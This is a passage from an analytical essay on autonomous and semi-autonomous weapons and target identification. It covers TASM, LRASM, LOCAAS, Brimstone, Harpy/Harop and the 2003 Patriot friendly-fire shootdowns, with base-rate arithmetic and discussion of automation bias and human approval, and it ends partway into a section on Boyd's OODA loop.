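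Harpoon offers a rough way to separate the effect of identification problems from that of the Soviet threat ending. It used a very similar radar seeker and was also on its own after launch, but its short flight left far fewer neutral ships for it to confuse with the target. The Navy kept Harpoon on its surface ships after TASM had gone, as one would expect if identification was the problem. But Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2* records that the Navy also took Harpoon off its submarines in 1997. Identification explains that poorly, because the missile had not become any worse at it. The lack of an enemy fleet explains it better. So the end of the Soviet threat probably explains when the Navy dropped TASM, while identification helps explain why it dropped the long-range missile and kept the short-range one on its surface ships.

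Giving up TASM was easier for the Navy because doing so would waste little money. Ships and submarines had launched 288 land-attack Tomahawks at Iraq in 1991, and in 1995 the Navy planned to rebuild its anti-ship Tomahawks as part of a new version.

Filipoff rejects the identification argument as ill-conceived. He argues that even a TASM that could not use its full range would have outranged Harpoon, and that a war with the Soviet Union might well have taken the Navy into crowded waters such as the Baltic and the Mediterranean. He suspects the real cause was a belief that sinking ships was a job for aircraft carriers. The Navy built only about 600 TASMs, roughly a tenth of its stock of Harpoons.

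There is good evidence that carrier officers disliked the missile from the beginning. Engel, in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, a study for the Naval War College, quotes the judgement that carrier admirals saw it as "a clear and present danger" to the mission of their aircraft. Harpoon's designers had limited its range to win those admirals over. The admirals' dislike is a strong explanation for why the Navy bought so few TASMs. It is a weaker explanation for the withdrawal, because the same admirals had put up with the missile for a decade and their dislike had nothing to do with the missile choosing its own target. They would have objected just as much to a long-range missile that a person steered all the way.

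Filipoff's point about range is stronger. A captain could have fired TASM at 100 miles instead of 250. With a fresh report, that would have cut the area to about 113 square miles and the expected number of neutral ships to fewer than one. But at that range TASM would have done much the same job as a Harpoon at a much higher price.

In this history, only the Submarine Review article directly addresses control of the decision to attack. It argued that a submarine's captain should not decide alone to attack a ship 200 miles away, because the captain might not have identified the target clearly, the missile could hit the wrong ship, and the political consequences could be serious. It proposed that a headquarters ashore, with access to all the available intelligence, should control such attacks. A headquarters could also coordinate several submarines, and the captains would not have to give away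 their positions by using the radio. Although the proposal moved the decision up the chain of command, most of the reasons for it concerned what the captain could not know about the target.

The data network remained in use after the missile was withdrawn. During the Gulf War, coalition navies used the network to enforce the blockade of Iraq by sending boarding parties only to suspicious ships instead of checking every ship. An hour-old position and a doubtful identity were good enough for this, because a sailor would inspect the hold before anyone took drastic action.

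### What LRASM changes

The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, is meant to do TASM's job with better sensors. In 2018 the B-1 bomber, which can carry 24 of them, became the first aircraft to get it. LRASM flies at about the same speed as TASM, so a target has about as long to move, but the missile can get more information in flight.

According to the shipping news site gCaptain, LRASM combines several kinds of sensor with a data link and a jam-resistant GPS receiver, and was designed to pick out a specific ship within a group. Like TASM, it listens for radar transmissions, which a ship can stop by switching off its radar. It also has an infrared camera that can compare a ship's shape, which is hard to change, with stored images.

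The data link reduces the area the missile has to search. If someone sends the missile a new position five minutes before it arrives, a 30-knot ship can move only 2.5 miles in that time. The search area falls from 707 square miles to about 20, and the expected number of neutral ships in it from 3.5 to 0.1. Almost any seeker would be good enough in those conditions. But someone must still be watching the target and the signal must get through, and an enemy will try to prevent both.

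If the link fails, the missile must again search the large circle, with only its sensors to identify the target. If the sensors wrongly accept one neutral ship in 20 and there are 3.5 neutral ships in the area, the missile would be prepared to attack at least one of them on about one flight in six. This is far better than TASM with only a radar echo, but it may still be too often for the Strait of Hormuz. The real error rate is presumably secret.

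LRASM counts as semi-autonomous so long as a crew has chosen the ship or group of ships to attack. Sending it to hunt for any destroyer of a given class would make it subject to the separate American approval rules for autonomous weapons. The Navy has also returned to the older Tomahawk, with a new anti-ship version, Block Va, that has a seeker for moving ships.

### LOCAAS and the missile launchers

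Targets are harder to identify on land than at sea because there are more objects to confuse with them and more places for them to hide. LOCAAS, a small American search missile, was designed for one of the hardest cases, mobile missile launchers. In 1991 Iraqi crews drove their ballistic missile launchers out of hiding, fired and drove off before aircraft could reach them. LOCAAS was meant to fly as far as 70 miles, search an area and attack any vehicle that matched its library of targets. At shorter distances it would have more fuel left and could search more ground.

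It used a laser to build a three-dimensional picture of the ground below. A missile launcher is a long, heavy lorry with a tube or rail on the back. That shape is fairly distinctive, but a fuel tanker can look similar from some angles or under a camouflage net.

Work writes that Pentagon leaders worried more about unintended attacks as the search area grew or the search went on for longer. The arithmetic is the same as for ships at sea. If there is one civilian lorry of roughly the right shape for every 10 square miles, and the software wrongly accepts 2 per cent of them, a missile that searches 62 square miles will meet about six and accept 0.12 on average. That might be a tolerable risk for one missile, but a hundred missiles searching a hundred such areas would accept about 12 civilian lorries as targets, and doubling the search area would double that number. A missile that had passed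 its tests could still pose this risk, because the testers decided how many civilian lorries were on the test range.

A data link would have let a person check the target or call off the attack. Work says it would also have added cost and given the enemy something new to interfere with. The added cost was a serious problem because LOCAAS was meant to be cheap.

His second worry is about control. He cites the Pentagon directive's requirement that a weapon finish its attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Better recognition software would not resolve this worry, because the commander might no longer want to hit a launcher that LOCAAS had identified perfectly. Friendly troops could have reached it during the search, or a ceasefire could have begun.

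However, the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, years after the LOCAAS tests, so it can hardly have guided the decision, though officials may well have had the same concern earlier. Work also gives no date or document for the decision, so money may have mattered more than he suggests. But he was later the Pentagon's second most senior official, and he offers LOCAAS as proof that the department will drop a promising weapon it considers too risky. Although his account flatters the Pentagon, LOCAAS is the clearest known case of an armed force rejecting an autonomous weapon because of what it might hit.

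### Brimstone in Afghanistan

Britain's Royal Air Force received a missile of this general kind, Brimstone, in 2005. It grew out of Cold War plans to stop columns of Soviet tanks. A jet could fire several at once from miles away. Each missile carried a small radar with a wavelength of about three millimetres, short enough to show some detail of a vehicle's shape, and compared the echoes with those expected from armoured vehicles. The crew could set where the search began and ended, and a missile that found no suitable target would destroy itself.

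The usual account is that British rules of engagement kept this version out of use in Afghanistan, because they required a person to pick out each target. The RAF then added a laser seeker to several hundred missiles. The aircraft's crew or a soldier on the ground pointed a laser at the target, and the missile homed on the reflection. This dual-mode version went into action in Afghanistan in 2009.

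The account is plausible and fits the order of events, but Britain does not publish its rules of engagement, so outsiders cannot check how they applied to Brimstone. The rules also may not have been the only obstacle. The Taliban had no tank columns and travelled on foot, on motorcycles and in the same kinds of pickup trucks as everyone else, so a radar built to recognise armour would have had almost no targets. Even without such a rule, the RAF would have had little use for the radar-only missile. The laser allowed an RAF crew to direct the missile at a particular pickup.

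The laser restrained the missile, because a person now chose the target. It also made the missile more useful by allowing it to attack objects with no distinctive signature, including a single moving car on a road with other cars.

The use of Brimstone in Libya suggests that the British did not object to the radar mode itself. In September 2011 two Tornado jets reportedly fired some two dozen Brimstones, guided by radar alone, at a column of armoured vehicles near Sebha, in the desert 400 miles south of Tripoli. Nobody could have held a laser on that many vehicles at once. The air force had kept people in charge of each shot in Afghanistan, but here it let the missiles select their own targets because government forces had gathered their armour in one place and little else nearby looked similar on radar.

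This suggests that target identification has been more of an obstacle than a general reluctance to give up decisions, but it is not conclusive, because the crews had apparently found the column before they fired. Under the American definitions, the attack was semi-autonomous, because the crews had selected a specific group of targets and left the missiles only the choice of which vehicle each would hit. Sending Brimstones to search the desert for any armour would have left them more of the decision, and there is no sign that the RAF did so.

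### Harpy and Harop

Air-defence radars, which hardly any civilians own, have signatures that are among the most distinctive of any object when they are operating. To detect aircraft, a radar has to transmit powerful pulses with a characteristic frequency and rhythm, and a receiver many miles away can often be used to identify the model from them.

Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed around the end of the 1980s, exploits this. It is a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead, launched from a sealed canister on a truck. It flies to an area that its users have chosen and circles there, for up to a couple of hours in the early version, listening for radars that match its library. When it detects one, it dives at the source. No operator watches through a camera or approves the attack. Under the definitions used here, it is an offensive autonomous weapon. Israel has sold it to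 several countries, including China, India and Turkey, so armed forces have not always refused such weapons.

The distinctive signature of Harpy's targets is probably most of the explanation. Harpy looks for radar pulses, which tractors do not transmit, so it does not need to tell a tank from a tractor. The number of neutral objects in the earlier calculation is therefore close to zero, and Harpy can search a large area without adding much of the risk that counted against TASM and LOCAAS.

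Some of the risk remains because the signature identifies the type of radar but not its owner. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use the S-300 air-defence system. Users can keep Harpy away from friendly radars, but only if someone knows where they all are. Harpy also cannot detect a hospital next to a radar, because the radar sends out the same pulses wherever it is parked. People have to consider the surroundings before launch, when they choose the area, and a mobile radar may have moved by the time the weapon arrives.

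The enemy can also remove the signature by switching off the radar, which leaves Harpy with nothing to home in on. The attacker may still benefit, because a silent radar cannot guide missiles at aircraft, and an air force may only need the radars kept off for two hours. A TASM that flew around without finding a signature achieved nothing comparable.

The same company later developed Harop, a larger relative of Harpy that it showed publicly in 2009. Harop carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can watch the camera's view, pick the target and break off the attack during the dive. The operator was probably added to widen the range of targets, rather than out of unease about Harpy's autonomy. Harpy can attack only radars that are transmitting, whereas Harop can also attack a radar that has gone quiet, a missile launcher, a command post or a vehicle. None of these sends out a signal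 to home in on, so a person has to recognise the target, as with laser-guided Brimstone.

Control may well have played a part too. An operator can react to something that has changed since launch, such as a bus pulling up beside the target, and commanders presumably like being able to call off an attack. But Israel went on offering Harpy alongside Harop, including a later version that stays in the air for longer. It is hard to see who would have kept buying Harpy if customers had mainly wanted to keep a person in the decision. An enemy can also jam the operator's link to the weapon, so that the operator can no longer see the target. This has since pushed makers of drones in Ukraine towards software that recognises targets on board.

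Having an operator does not guarantee a careful choice of target either. In April 2016, during four days of fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Azerbaijani Harop reportedly hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven people. A Harpy would not have attacked the bus, because the bus had no radar.

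## Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003: friendly aircraft taken for enemies

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aviators. A third friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* pointed out that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so every aircraft a Patriot crew could have hit was friendly.

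Patriot is a US Army system for defending airfields, headquarters and troops against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two operators sit at screens. Computers classify each object the radar tracks as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile, based on its speed, its path and whether it answers identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. Each class has its own symbol on the screens. A battalion command post receives tracks from several batteries and can order those batteries to fire.

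### How Patriot came to fire automatically

Like Aegis, Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly flies that high, and few people would have worried about a mistaken launch in a nuclear war, but Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

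The Army changed its mind about automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through every step of an attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud missiles. The Army said that Patriots had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds they targeted, and later cut the claim to 24. The Los Angeles Times reported that a congressional study found good evidence for between zero and four interceptions. There were also stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army still came out of the war confident in automatic mode, and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 that warned against this, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

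The Army had accepted automatic fire from Patriot because time was short, as the Navy had with Phalanx. Friendly pilots can stay clear of Phalanx, but coalition pilots had to cross airspace covered by Patriot to get home.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

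According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it started its descent, so the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

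The operators challenged the aircraft in IFF Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, and got no reply. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The investigators thought this made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have disabled both modes.

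The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, or less than ten seconds, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The ministry's figure is probably better, because its investigators had witness statements from both Britain and the United States, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited, but a crew that waits to see whether a real anti-radiation missile changes course may not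 survive.

The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). British investigators listed the transponder as a contributing factor, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the route that planners had set for returning aircraft.

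The British explanation is more convincing. Transponders fail in every war, so a safe procedure must allow for a friendly aircraft that does not respond. Anti-radiation missiles are also usually fired from aircraft, and Iraq was not flying any. Remembering this would have given the crew good reason to doubt the symbol, but the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and taught them little about recognising false alarms.

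### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar, disabling the battery but injuring no one.

Much less is public about this incident. The Los Angeles Times does not report how the Patriot system had classified the F-16, what IFF returned or how long the pilot had to react. It quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, who thought the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the aircraft but may not have known the radar was a Patriot's. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, likewise describes an attack on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

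If so, the pilot apparently treated a radar lock as proof of an enemy, the same kind of mistake the Patriot computer made when it classified a descending, silent aircraft as an incoming missile. The American pilot's anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot battery a day after a Patriot crew, fearing such a missile, had killed two British airmen.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Some units left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing until someone made them ready but also contributed to the next accident.

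Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the others seem more certain, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

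Hawley disagrees on two points. He writes that the track was a false one produced by electromagnetic interference, and did not come from the aircraft. A Patriot missile flew toward the nonexistent ballistic missile, turned on its seeker and detected the F/A-18. He also writes that the officer in charge at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" only to prepare, not to launch. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

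Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, supports Hawley's account of the order. Robert Riggs, a television reporter from Dallas, had spent part of the war with the battalion, though he relied on unnamed Army sources for the accident. They told him the symbol on the battery's screen looked more credible than any false track the crew had seen. The system showed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point on the battery's own position and several batteries tracking the same object. An operator could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone did.

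Unlike Central Command's summary, Hawley's account explains how operators could have mistaken an aircraft for something much faster, which is a good reason to prefer it. It also implies that IFF could not have prevented the launch, because there was nothing at the false track's position to answer a challenge. None of the accounts gives an IFF result or an exact time, but all suggest that the crew had only seconds. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so a fuller reconstruction may be impossible.

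### What the Defense Science Board found

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance in Iraq. It judged the defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriot crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and had certainly or probably stopped every one. The Board also described what had gone wrong with friendly aircraft.

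The Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Many exercises had already shown the same problem, and the Board was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair.

The Board also criticised the links between Patriot and other sensors. Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft had no links for routinely exchanging data and no means of working out which of their tracks belonged to the same object, although people tended to assume they had both. A battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with its own battalion command post as its closest contact, and some batteries had only a weak connection even to that.

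More links help only if they bring in independent evidence. Suppose two sensors each mistake an aircraft for a missile once in 1,000 observations. If their errors have separate causes, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in a million. But if interference affects both in the same way, they will often be wrong together, and the second sensor will make operators more confident while adding little evidence. This seems to have happened near Karbala, where two Patriot batteries and a command post reinforced one another's mistake. A report from an AWACS aircraft, which has a different kind of radar and looks down from a different place, would have been more useful than a report from a third Patriot battery.

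The last shortfall was that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but thought it poorly suited to Iraq, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended that operators take a larger part in running the battery.

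### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

This mismatch is an example of the base-rate problem. When real targets are very rare, a large share of the alarms from even an extremely accurate test will be false.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that the Board examined, and Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is about 4,600 friendly flights per missile, which the Board rounds down to 4,000 to one. If each of the roughly 60 batteries had observed every flight once, they would have made 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million observations of friendly aircraft. Many flights never came near most batteries, while others passed the same one more than once, but the Board also puts the possible number of observations in the millions.

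Suppose a system observed friendly aircraft one million times and, at an invented error rate of one in 500,000, wrongly declared a missile twice. If crews fired on both, and on nine real missiles, two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, would be against friendly aircraft. Hawley reports the same share for American Patriot units in the war. A system could therefore be right about friendly aircraft 99.9998 per cent of the time and still have such a record. The error rate used here is a round number chosen to fit Hawley's figure, so the match is not evidence of the real rate.

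The same arithmetic gives very different results in other wars or with a better system:

| Wrong declarations per observation | Real missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged | Friendly share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 in 5 million | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |

Facing ten times as many enemy missiles would improve the percentage as much as making the software ten times better, but it would not save either aircraft. The percentage alone is therefore a poor measure of how good a system is. For a pilot, the number of friendly aircraft it hits matters more.

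Such a low error rate is also very hard to check before a war. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in 500,000 observations, testers would need about 1.5 million independent observations without an error. The new version of Patriot's missile, the PAC-3, had been through only four operational tests before the invasion, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The risk is concentrated on flights that resemble a threat, such as a jet with a dead transponder descending towards a radar, whereas the illustration assumes that it is spread evenly over a million observations. Commanders can therefore reduce the risk without perfect software, by setting corridors for returning aircraft, as the Board proposed, or by narrowing the classification criteria to weapons that the enemy has, as the British investigators wanted.

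### "Undisciplined automation"

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, wanted to know why the crews had not been more vigilant. He described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In 2004 Hawley's team read the investigators' documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

They traced the accidents to decisions other people had made years before. Hawley calls the underlying fault "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without enough regard for the effect on the operators, who are left with whatever work the machine cannot do. Patriot's developers had given little attention to what that work was, whether people could do it, how to train them for it, and how reliable the crew and the machine would be together.

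Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct this, and the Army did not cover it in crew training. Crews instead learned a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and Army investigators said their training relied on rote drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concluded that, as a result, crews showed automation bias and accepted the machine's classification even when they had reason to doubt it.

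Hawley had predicted such accidents in 1992, so he had an interest in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board and the British investigators reached much the same view of the automation and the training. Hawley also criticized specialists in his own field. He reviewed some 20 years of Army reports on how well Patriot suited its operators and found that these specialists had mostly examined controls and displays. They had never discussed whether a crew could effectively supervise the system, even though the Vincennes incident was a widely studied warning.

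The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, but Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode. Operators need to know the system well enough to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, which he thinks takes years of practice.

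### What the Army changed, and what lasted

The quickest change came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units. After the F/A-18 accident, it barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to ask for approval, so Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, and the Patriots did not fire again. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force.

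Commanders took back control of firing because the Patriot system had misidentified aircraft. They had not been reluctant to give up that control when the war began. But the habits and interests of the services may help explain why the restriction lasted so long. Air Force pilots flew through the airspace that the Army's missiles covered, so the Air Force had more to fear from a mistaken launch than from a delayed one.

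The Army also added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. The Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes this as a better version of leaving the launchers on standby and a step back from full automation. The Army also tried out a larger command post, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, because it had accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough to manage an air battle.

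Training changed less. According to Hawley, the unit that tested the new command post and software in 2006 completed its training without reaching the required performance. During the test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more skill than the Army's training standard provided, but the request to release it mostly did not address the problem. The Pentagon's director of testing, quoted in the Armed Forces Journal article, reached the same conclusion about a later Patriot test.

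By 2017 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, and instructors taught crews how to question its classifications. But the Army had found it harder to change how it trained and assigned people than to add a switch. Courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. In tests, crews continued to make the same sorts of error when events did not follow the script.

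### People also misidentify aircraft

Defenders of automation can reply that people make the same mistakes without it. Their strongest example is from 14 April 1994, when two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. This was in daylight, in a no-fly zone where there was no battle. The Black Hawk crews were using the wrong Mode 1 code for the area, and the F-15s' Mode 4 challenges did not get a lasting friendly reply. The pilots then flew past for a closer look and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried external fuel tanks, for Russian-built Mi-24 gunships. The AWACS crew responsible for controlling the area had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not intervene.

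The pilots had several minutes, a second person to look at the target and a radar aircraft to consult, while the Patriot crews had less time and less help. The pilots still killed more people than died in the two Patriot accidents combined. They probably expected an enemy, because their orders had not told them to expect friendly helicopters there, and a quick look at an unfamiliar shape did not correct that expectation.

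In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg similarly mistook returning F/A-18s for Houthi anti-ship missiles. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Air Force Times account adds that the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Hawley had found similar faults in Patriot units 20 years earlier.

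On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six aviators ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, which suggested missiles fired from the ground. The next day, however, people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). A *Wall Street Journal* report, summarised in Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, described a single Kuwaiti jet that may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace.

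If these reports are right, a pilot made the mistake three times. A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that the normal procedure is to challenge the other aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, to go and look at it. He found it hard to see how anyone could take an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. Because the crews survived, he inferred that the missiles had come from behind and were probably heat-seeking, with small warheads. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so Kuwaiti forces may well have been expecting another attack.

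Neither government appears to have published final findings. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, in a version covering events up to September 2026, still relies on Central Command's March statement. The Kuwaiti pilot's suspected role is therefore well sourced but unconfirmed.

Another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces. The pilot ejected safely. Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" in its preliminary assessment, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed*. The Los Angeles Times' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after friendly fire by another U.S. aircraft* (2026) reported that the Pentagon has adopted that phrase in place of "friendly fire". The full investigation is still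 open.

These cases show that a person's judgement does not guarantee correct identification, but not that machines are better at it. A comparison would need both the number of accidents and how often pilots and crews correctly hold their fire, and nobody has published the second figure.

### What human approval adds

People had a part in both Patriot shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and chose to fire. In the F/A-18 accident, an officer gave the order that triggered the launch, apparently without meaning to cause one. A rule requiring only human approval would have been met in the first case and arguably in the second.

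Human approval did not do much to assign responsibility either. Central Command disciplined nobody for the two accidents. According to Hawley, an Army board had recommended reprimanding the command post officer for not stopping the engagement after launch, which Hawley thought unfair. After the Black Hawk shootdown, only one officer, an AWACS controller, stood trial, and a court martial acquitted him. The Navy did remove the captain of the Gettysburg from command. When a person approves an attack, investigators have someone to question, but they may well conclude that the person followed the training and the rules.

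Approval can still improve identification, and the best evidence comes from the same Patriot battalion. On the night White died, the other F/A-18 also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. Riggs reports that this battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had fired on White saw 15 missiles on its screens at once. It had lost contact with its command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. Riggs's sources believed these tracks were friendly aircraft.

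Riggs also writes that Patriot radars showed hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment. If that is right, the software was much worse than the illustration above assumes, and the crews prevented many more accidents than they caused. Some of the tracks, though, may have disappeared before anyone had to decide whether to fire. Some of his evidence comes from anonymous sources, but he saw some of the false alarms himself. During one, before the invasion, a contractor ran into a command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

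Unlike the officers who fired, those who held fire had time, a reason to doubt the symbol and separate evidence to check it against. An operator who has only the symbol can do little more than repeat the machine's classification.

Checking targets can also lead a crew to reject real missiles. In another invented example, a well-trained crew rejects 90 per cent of false alarms but also 5 per cent of real missiles. With two false alarms and nine missiles, the crew would on average save 1.8 friendly aircraft and let through 0.45 missiles. Most commanders would probably accept that trade-off, although one missile could kill many people in a crowded camp. With 90 missiles, the same check would still save 1.8 aircraft but would let through 4.5 missiles, and the crew might not have time to make it at all. Hawley therefore accepts a high level of automation against large salvos, but commanders have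 to choose the setting before they know how large the attack will be.

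## What commanders fear losing: the OODA loop and experiments with officers

An officer who sets a Patriot battery to automatic before a raid in effect decides in advance how to treat every object that will appear, and gives up the chance to decide differently during the raid. Military writers usually discuss this loss in terms of John Boyd's OODA loop. People who want to automate more of the decision also use Boyd's theory, but they draw a different lesson from it.

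### Boyd's loop and the place of orientation

Boyd began with dogfights, having flown the F-86 against the MiG-15 in Korea. The MiG could climb faster and fly higher, but the F-86's bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view, and its powered controls let him change quickly from one manoeuvre to the next. Suppose an F-86 turns left and a MiG starts to follow. If the F-86 reverses to the right before the MiG pilot has finished responding, the MiG is turning the wrong way. After two or three such exchanges, the MiG pilot is reacting to positions the F-86 left several seconds earlier.

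Over the next two decades Boyd extended the idea from pilots to whole armies, mostly in long briefings. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces its influence on the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* of 1989. As Boyd developed the theory, orientation became its central step.

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) distinguishes the "simple" loop, four steps in a circle, from the "real" one that Boyd drew in a 1995 briefing, where orientation influences all the other steps. Orientation was Boyd's term for the picture of the world that a person brings to new information. He traced this picture to genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience and current circumstances. Orientation affects what people notice as well as what they conclude,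 which would explain how a petty officer on the Vincennes could report that a climbing airliner was descending.

Speed matters less in Boyd's theory than in most retellings of it. Raska writes that Boyd saw the real advantage in disrupting the enemy's orientation, so that uncertainty and mistrust spread until the enemy can no longer act sensibly. A force can do that slowly, as the Allies did before the Normandy landings in 1944, when they spent months building up a fictitious army opposite Calais. The deception kept German divisions in the wrong place for weeks.

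American pilots over Vietnam had fast aircraft and radar-guided missiles, but fewer than 12 per cent of their Sparrow missiles worked as intended. According to Raska, the US Navy's results improved dramatically after it set up the Top Gun school in 1969 to give pilots realistic practice. The weapons also improved over those years, so training cannot explain all of the improvement, but such training follows from Boyd's fuller theory.

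Johnson lists the complaints of the OODA loop's many critics, who say that it is too simple, too abstract and impossible to falsify, and that outside air combat it is of little use for understanding nuclear crises, civil wars or insurgencies. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think, not as a tested model. That reply is fair, but an analogy can't prove that the faster side wins or that automation will fail.

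### The argument for removing the human step

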